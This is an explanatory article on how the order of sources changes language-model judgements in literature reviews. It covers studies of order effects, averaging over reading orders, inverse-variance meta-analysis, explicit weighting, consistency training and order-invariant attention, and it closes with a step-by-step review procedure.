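In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran the largest order-swapped test of scientific judgement. They used language models to turn published machine-learning papers into 1,858 short experiment proposals and to make a copy of each with one methodological flaw. A typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Models then had to choose the sounder proposal in each pair, once with the original first and once with the flawed copy first.

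The study reports two kinds of accuracy. Per-order accuracy counts every choice separately, while both-orders accuracy gives credit only if the model picks the original both times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% on the first and 43% on the second. The difference between the two scores is half the share of pairs that the model got right in only one order:

| Model | Pairs right in only one order |
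| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% |

The newer Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both orders 78% of the time.

These shares overstate the order effect in two ways. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had already solved in both orders, which left the harder ones. They also mostly ran each order once, so the shares include random variation. But random errors would split evenly between the two orders, and these usually did not. Models that were right in only one order were often right when the original came first, which means they showed a primacy effect by choosing the first proposal both times.

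Reading a model's explanation would not have revealed that its conclusion depended on reading order. When models were right in only one order, their reasoning in that order identified the exact flaw 86% of the time. In the reverse order, they sometimes defended the same flaw. One model called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag in one order, but argued in the other that the exclusion dealt with the issue perfectly.

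Even when their answers stayed correct, several models were less confident and reasoned longer when the original came second. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair, so its confidence ratings couldn't be used to detect an effect of order.

Scoring each proposal alone removes the order effect, but accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower than with side-by-side comparison. A reviewer comparing two studies may therefore do better to show them together, once in each order. However, the task compared two nearly identical proposals, and a review usually has to combine studies that differ in many ways.

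### Removing one source at a time

An order test does not show which source a conclusion depends on. Removing one study at a time, along with every report of it, can show this more reliably than asking the model which source mattered most.

influence of a study = result with all studies − result without that study

A large, careful trial should affect the conclusion more than a small one, so a large influence is not necessarily a fault. A meta-analysis can provide a benchmark for how much influence each trial should have. Suppose the small standing-desk trial had 100 workers and found that pain fell by 1 point, while the larger one had 400 and found no change. If the results varied equally from worker to worker in both trials, the weighted average is a fall of 0.2 points. An agent that reports a fall of 0.5 points with both trials and no change without the small one has given the small trial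 two and a half times its proper weight.

Repeating the removal with the studies in a different order shows whether that weight depends on position. If the small trial's influence is 0.6 points when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes last, coming first doubles its influence. With ten studies, two orders and five runs each, the full test takes 110 runs, so it makes sense to start with the studies that seem most likely to matter. If two studies support the same conclusion, the tester should also try removing both at once.

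### What a review should report

Paruchuri and colleagues propose that developers report flip rates alongside accuracy, and they found no flip rate in any of the model documentation they checked. For a single review, readers need the following to judge whether order could have affected the conclusion:

- the exact question and instructions, the model version, its settings and the dates of the runs
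- the evidence set, grouped by study, with anything the agent could not open
- the orders used, how the tester chose them and the number of runs in each
- the main outcome and what counted as a change, with the date when the tester fixed them
- the number of flips between orders and between identical runs, as counts as well as percentages
- how many flips favoured the side read first
- every failed run or refusal, since leaving these out can bias the comparison
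- any study whose removal changed the conclusion

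## Reducing the influence of order and framing

Some safeguards work before the model weighs any evidence. A neutral question, an instruction to look for contrary evidence and a separate filter on search results affect which sources the model reads. Grouping reports by study and stating probabilities in a standard form affect how the evidence is presented. Once the sources are in the context window, their order can still influence the conclusion, and the remaining safeguards address this effect.

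| Safeguard | What it changes | Cost | Errors it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging over orders | Which sources come early or late | At least twice as many runs | Double counting, spin, missing studies |
| Separate reading and a fixed rule | Whether one study affects how the model reads another | One or two runs per study | Extraction errors, an unsuitable rule, missed connections between studies |
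| Explicit weights | How much the model should count each source | A scoring run per source | Bad weights, and perhaps order effects |
| Training for consistency | How the model responds to order | Training data and computing time | Consistent wrong answers, some order effects |
| Order-invariant attention | How sources interact inside the model | Access to the model's code, and sometimes accuracy | Nearly everything except order effects |

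### Averaging over reading orders

Counterbalancing means using several reading orders so that each source or side appears early and late equally often. Averaging the results then cancels much of the advantage that comes from position. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and positive values favour the claim. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio adds the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds.

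Suppose the evidence favours a claim by 0.4, and whichever side the model reads first gains 1.0.

| Reading order | Log-odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting side first | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 80% |
| Opposing side first | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 35% |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.4 | 60% |

Averaging the two probabilities gives 58%, which is close but not exact. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves the general result for a model choosing between options. If each position adds a fixed amount to an option's score, rotating the options through every position and averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes the effect completely, while averaging the probabilities themselves does not. Asking the model for a probability instead of a verdict also helps. In this example, the verdicts would be "yes" and "no", which hides that the evidence leans towards "yes".

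Averaging the results from both orders cancels the order effect exactly only if coming first helps both sides equally. If coming first added 1.0 for the supporting side but only 0.2 for the opposing side, a correct score of 0.4 would become 1.4 in one order and 0.2 in the other, and the average of 0.8 would be too favourable. Averaging also cannot restore evidence that a model discounts in every order. Under the law that Kawada and Kellis fitted, a model that gives its earlier opinion a weight of 0.4 and reads items worth 1.5 and −0.5 would end at 0.1 in one order and 1.3 in the other. The average is 0.7, but the correct total is 1.0.

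Using two orders may provide most of the benefit of using more. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trained a system on scores from a language-model judge. On one task, the system's accuracy was 79.0% when the judge saw the candidates in one order, 80.9% with two, and 81.0% with three or four. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that, with ten orders, balancing the positions exactly was hardly better than shuffling at random. Averaging over balanced orders matched human ratings better than a single fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly with the judges that had the strongest position bias. Neither test involved conflicting studies, so two is a sensible starting point but has not been shown to be the best number.

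*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* found that averaging a model's scores over ten passage orders reduced order dependence but left a good deal of it. A small model scored up to 100 passages in batches of 20, and a fixed cutoff determined which to keep. When the passages were reshuffled, the sets kept had an average overlap of 0.44, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap between one ten-order average and another was 0.71, but each average took ten times as much scoring. In a separate task, a second model answered questions from the five highest-scoring passages. Its answers changed 22.1% of the time with single orders and 15.7% of the time with ten-order averages.

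Answers can become more stable without becoming better. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that averaging each order with its reverse mainly makes answers change less often, partly because the model consistently picks the same wrong option.

An alternative that needs less computation is to estimate a model's position preference and subtract it. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) reports that this matched or beat averaging over ten orders on a very small ranking model, with only one extra pass through the model. However, *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* found that the same method made no measurable difference to which passages the model kept. A reviewer should test such a correction on the model they plan to use.

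### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging results across source orders cancels an error only if the error changes direction when the order changes. Double counting and spin favour the same side in every order, so averaging does not remove them. The next table keeps the advantage of 1.0 for the side read first and adds one other error at a time.

| Other error | Supporting side first | Opposing side first | Average | Correct answer |
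| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A press release counts as another study worth 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Spin makes a supporting study look 0.5 stronger | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The search misses an opposing study worth −0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The gap between the two orders is 2.0 in every row, so an order test would not reveal any of the other errors. The missing study is the hardest to notice because its row looks exactly like the row with no other error.

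Averaging the conclusions of agents that search separately gives a study more weight if more agents found it, since each agent may have read different sources. Suppose one study adds 1.2 to the log-odds and another subtracts 0.8, so the correct total is 0.4. If all four agents find the favourable study but only one finds the unfavourable study, three agents finish at 1.2 and one at 0.4. Their average is 1.0, which gives a probability of 73% instead of 60%. The unfavourable study has received only a quarter of its proper weight, perhaps only because it ranks lower in search results.

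Separate searches are still useful for finding more studies if the reviewer pools the sources and then gives them to the model in several orders. The searches then add evidence without also counting as votes on the conclusion.

### Reading each source in a separate call

Even if the model summarises each study in a separate conversation, the order of the summaries can still affect how it compares them. To avoid this, the model can record each study's findings in a fixed form, and ordinary software can combine the forms by a rule the reviewer chose in advance.

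Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, give a strong reason to leave the combining to software. They gave 15 models collections of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, was more common. The majority label applied to 55% of the items. They used only items that two of the models had classified correctly when shown them individually, then arranged each collection in seven ways.

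For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements of the items, although two of the models rarely finished the task. Models generally did best when the items with the more common label came first. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items, mostly those near the beginning. Chen and colleagues also told three models to check every item, or to count in groups and add the totals, but neither instruction consistently helped.

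Labelling each item separately and counting the labels would be far more reliable. Even if a model labelled items with only 90% accuracy, and its errors were independent, the count would give the wrong majority about once in a billion collections. Chen and colleagues recommend investigating this approach but did not test it. Most literature reviews include far fewer than 2,000 studies. With 100 items, the order effects were still visible, but the models' reasoning covered nearly all the items.

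### Combining two trials by inverse variance

When studies report comparable numbers, the usual rule is an inverse-variance meta-analysis. It gives each study a weight based on its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of its result:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

pooled effect = (weight₁ × effect₁ + weight₂ × effect₂) ÷ (weight₁ + weight₂)

pooled standard error = √(1 ÷ (weight₁ + weight₂))

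Take the two invented standing-desk trials, with 100 and 400 workers.

| Trial | Reduction in pain | Standard error | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1.0 points | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| Larger | 0.0 points | 0.2 | 25 |
| Pooled | 0.2 points | 0.18 | 31.25 |

The pooled effect is (6.25 × 1.0 + 25 × 0.0) ÷ 31.25 = 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.55.

Although reading order cannot change this result, the choice of formula can. The result assumes that both trials measure the same true effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials, and adds an estimate of that variation to each trial's variance. One common method gives an extra variance of 0.4 here, although an estimate from only two trials is very rough. Adding it brings the weights much closer together, at 1.8 and 2.3, and raises the pooled reduction to 0.44 points, with an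 interval from −0.53 to 1.41. This more than doubles the original estimate, so the reviewer should choose the formula before seeing the results.

*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes an open-source system in which language models screen studies and extract data, statistical software does the meta-analysis, and people must approve the main decisions. Lin and Yeh estimate that the model calls cost $15 to $30 for a review of five to ten studies. They report no test of the system's accuracy, so their paper is evidence that the approach is affordable, but not that it gives correct answers.

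### Explicit updates in AutoDiscovery and BaRe-Mem

Some studies do not report numbers that a meta-analysis can combine. A system can still use a stated rule to update its confidence. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built such a rule into an agent that looks for surprising patterns in datasets. The agent asks a model several times whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the result of an analysis, and asks the same number of times again. If n is the number of questions each time, the average belief is:

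before the result = (1 + "true" answers before) ÷ (2 + n)

after the result = (1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) ÷ (2 + 2n)

If a model answered "true" to three of ten questions before and nine of ten after, the belief would rise from 33% to 59%. This calculation is easier to check than a model's statement that it has become more confident. In a version adapted for literature reviews, a model could judge each study in a separate call and software could add up the answers, so the total would not depend on the order of the studies.

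The formula is better suited to measuring surprise than to estimating the truth. If a model answers "true" zero times before a result and ten times after it, the calculated belief is 50%, even if the result is conclusive. The answers also all come from one model, so asking 100 times instead of ten makes the belief look more certain without adding any evidence. Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets and found that about two-thirds of the findings that surprised the model also surprised people with relevant training. They did not test it on literature reviews.

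*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) uses an explicit update to decide how much a model should trust advice from other models. The memory records whether each adviser's past answers were correct and stores these records as running sums. Feng and colleagues prove that a fixed set of checked answers produces the same final estimate in any order.

A simplified version with one adviser and no details about the questions illustrates this. Each correct answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, and the estimate starts at 50%.

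| Order of answers | After one | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, right, wrong | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Wrong, right, right | 34% | 50% | 59% |

The final estimates are the same regardless of the order of the answers, but the intermediate estimates differ, so an agent that acts on the memory before all the answers arrive can still behave differently. The proof also covers only the memory, not the model that receives the advice.

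On a set of difficult tasks, one model answered 66.5% of questions correctly without advice. When nearly all the advice was wrong, its accuracy fell to 50.6% with ordinary consultation but was 68.6% with a memory that tracked advisers' reliability. This is good evidence that tracking reliability protects against bad advice. However, the memory needs questions with checked answers, which a reviewer rarely has for the subject of a new review. It also rates advisers, so someone would have to adapt and test it before using it to rate studies.

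### What separate reading loses

Studies sometimes need to be read together. For example, if most workers in the larger standing-desk trial never raised their desks, that could explain why its results differ from another trial's. A model that reads the larger trial alone won't see the disagreement and may leave this detail out of its form. It may also miss that two reports describe the same participants, or that two trials define back pain differently.

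*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* tested the value of shared context by having one trained model score passages both together and one at a time. For questions that required information from two passages, scoring them together raised ranking quality by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made no detectable difference when the model only had to judge whether each passage was relevant. Reading sources separately therefore seems safe for screening and data extraction, but less suitable for explaining why studies conflict.

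A reviewer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by giving a model all the completed forms in several orders. The reviewer should use this step to find overlaps, differences in definitions and possible explanations, and return to the full papers where necessary. Any change to an extracted number or to the rule for combining results should have a stated reason.

### Explicit weights and evidence order

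A reviewer may want a model to write the synthesis but give more weight to better evidence. Putting the best evidence first would rely on a primacy effect, which the model may not have. Stating a numerical weight beside each source is more transparent.

In *When Evidence Conflicts: Reliability-aware Meta-review Generation*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on peer reviews. A meta-review summarises several reviewers' opinions of one paper. Their system extracts each opinion, and a separate model scores how specific, rational, well justified and plausible it is. Where positive and negative opinions conflict, the system reduces the weight of poorly supported ones, but by no more than half at this stage, so a minority view does not disappear. It then multiplies the weight by a quality score for the whole review.

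The finished system gives the weights to a model and sorts the opinions from highest to lowest weight, so any improvement could come from the weights or from the order. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment on 100 papers and compared the results with meta-reviews written by people. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share.

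| Weights shown | Order of opinions | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Random | 27.82 |
| Yes | Random | 28.94 |
| Yes | Highest weight first | 29.15 |

Adding the weights raised the score by 1.12 points, while sorting the weighted opinions added only 0.21. This suggests that the weights matter more than the order. But the experiment did not test sorting without weights, so it does not show how well sorting would work alone. The scores also have no reported margins of error. They measure how many words a summary shares with a human one, and a higher score does not prove that the conclusion is sounder.

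The experiment did not test whether weights make a model less sensitive to order. In the invented disputes that Zhang, Jiang and Lu used, adding a rule for weighing evidence barely changed the effect of text order. A reviewer who supplies weights should therefore still shuffle the sources, and base the weights on study design, size and risk of bias rather than on how convincing the text sounds.

### Training for consistent answers

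Developers can also train a model to give the same answer when its input is reordered. The obvious method is to include each training example in several orders. Chu, Wang and colleagues found in *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) that this usually made answers more consistent but less accurate. They trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on five tasks. Compared with ordinary training, using eight orders increased consistency in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task but lowered accuracy in 14.

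Their alternative, Dual Group Advantage Optimization, rewards correct answers and consistent correctness together. The model answers the same question in eight orders, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training signal is the average of two comparisons:

- the question's average score minus the average for all questions in the batch
- the individual answer's score minus the question's average score

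Suppose the batch average is 0.5. If a model answers a question correctly in six of eight orders, the question's average is 0.75. Each correct answer receives a signal of +0.25 and each wrong answer −0.25. If the model is wrong in all eight orders, every answer receives −0.25, so the model cannot benefit from being consistently wrong.

These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of questions, each with one relevant document among five. Consistency is the share of the eight orders that produced the most common answer, averaged over questions.

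| Method | SearchQA accuracy | SearchQA consistency | SQuAD accuracy | SQuAD consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 58.7% | 81.2% | 73.7% | 89.0% |
| Training on eight orders | 56.3% | 86.5% | 58.1% | 82.6% |
| Dual Group Advantage Optimization | 62.5% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 89.6% |
| Instruction to ignore order | 58.4% | 81.1% | 73.4% | 89.1% |

The new method improved accuracy in all 15 combinations and consistency in 14, though many gains were smaller than one point. The instruction to ignore order made almost no difference.

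*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models on the answers they give when documents appear in different orders. Five documents have 120 possible orders. To save compute, the system groups the model's internal states across these orders and generates one answer from each group instead of generating all 120 answers. It then trains the model to prefer the correct answer, or "I don't know" if the documents do not contain it and the model was wrong in every order.

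Training that included an order-stability step raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy across three question sets and two search systems from 45.7% to 52.3%. Much of that gain probably came from training the model to prefer correct answers, because accuracy reached 50.3% without the order-stability step. The model remained highly sensitive to order. When the relevant document came first, rearranging the others could produce a wrong answer for 50.8% of questions before training and 28.3% after. When it came last, the share fell from 84.4% to 73.0%.

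*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* trained a model to score passages accurately while penalising differences between a passage's scores in two orders. After this training, the sets of passages the model kept under different orders overlapped by 0.84, compared with 0.66 after ordinary training. Answers based on those passages changed 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.7%. On both measures, one run of the trained model was more stable than the average of ten runs of the untrained model. On a third task, choosing the best and worst responses for preference training, averaging ten runs of the untrained model was slightly more stable. Ranking quality did not decline, and averaging several runs of the trained model further reduced the remaining instability.

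These results are good evidence that training can reduce order effects without lowering accuracy, but weak evidence about how the same training would affect a review of contested trials. Most of the models tested were small, and the questions usually had known answers in one or two documents. Users of commercial research agents usually cannot retrain them, but they can choose the agent with the lowest excess flip rate on a test set.

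### Attention that ignores document order

Another approach changes how a model processes the documents. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) introduced PINE, which removes causal masking between documents so that attention runs in both directions. PINE also assigns positions to documents based on the attention scores between them instead of their order in the prompt.

Order-invariant attention can reduce accuracy because the model was not trained with it. When Chu and colleagues applied PINE to Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on all five tasks. Consistency also fell, by 6 to 8 points, which is surprising for a method designed to ignore order. These drops may come from their implementation or from combining PINE with a model trained for ordinary attention, so they are stronger evidence that PINE is hard to add to an existing model than that order-invariant attention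 fails in principle.

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different design for models that process text and images. The design gives the candidate items the same positions and prevents them from exchanging information. Reordering the items still changed the output slightly because computers round numbers, so adding the same values in another order can give a slightly different result. Fixing the order of the calculations removed those differences in the experiment, but doing so in an unmodified model did not remove the main order effect.

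Blocking attention between documents, like reading them in separate calls, prevents the model from using one document to interpret another as it processes them. Allowing attention in both directions keeps that ability but requires more changes to how the model works.

### A procedure for quick answers and high-stakes reviews

For a quick answer, three runs are a reasonable minimum:

1. Run the agent once with a neutral question and save the sources it opens.
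2. Group the sources by study and give them to a model in a new conversation. Ask for the direction of the effect, a probability and any conflicts between studies.
3. Repeat step 2 in another new conversation, with the sources in reverse order and the mirror-image question.

If the two answers agree, the reviewer can convert their log-odds to refer to the same claim and then average them. If they disagree, the reviewer should call the result unclear or run more tests, because order, wording or chance could have caused the difference. This procedure relies on one search, so agreement does not mean that the agent found every important study.

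A review that will guide treatment or policy needs much more. Suppose the searches return 300 records, and screening the abstracts leaves 40 papers.

| Step | Model runs | Runs in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the protocol, two mirror-image questions and the rule for combining results | None | 0 |
| Run four separate searches, including one for contrary results, and pool the sources | 4 | 4 |
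| Have two models screen each abstract alone, and keep it if either accepts it | 2 per record | 600 |
| Have two models check each remaining paper alone and extract its data | 2 per paper | 80 |
| Group the reports, correct the data and calculate the meta-analysis | None | 0 |
| Compare the completed study forms in four orders, with both questions, three times each | 24 | 24 |
| Total | | 708 |

The 600 screening runs are short and a reviewer can automate them, so they may take less work than the four searches. The four reading orders should be two random orders and their reverses. Running each combination three times provides the same-order baseline. Software can recalculate the meta-analysis leaving out one study at a time, with no further model runs. These numbers are rules of thumb, and a review with closely balanced evidence may need more repeats.

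Reviewers should take the main estimate from the meta-analysis when the studies are similar enough to combine. They can then use the 24 comparison runs to look for reasons to question it, such as two reports of one trial or a difference between patient groups. If the model's conclusions vary more between source orders than between identical runs, people should compare the full papers, and reviewers should withhold a firm conclusion if the conflict remains. People should also check every number used for the main outcome against the original paper, because two models can make the same extraction error.
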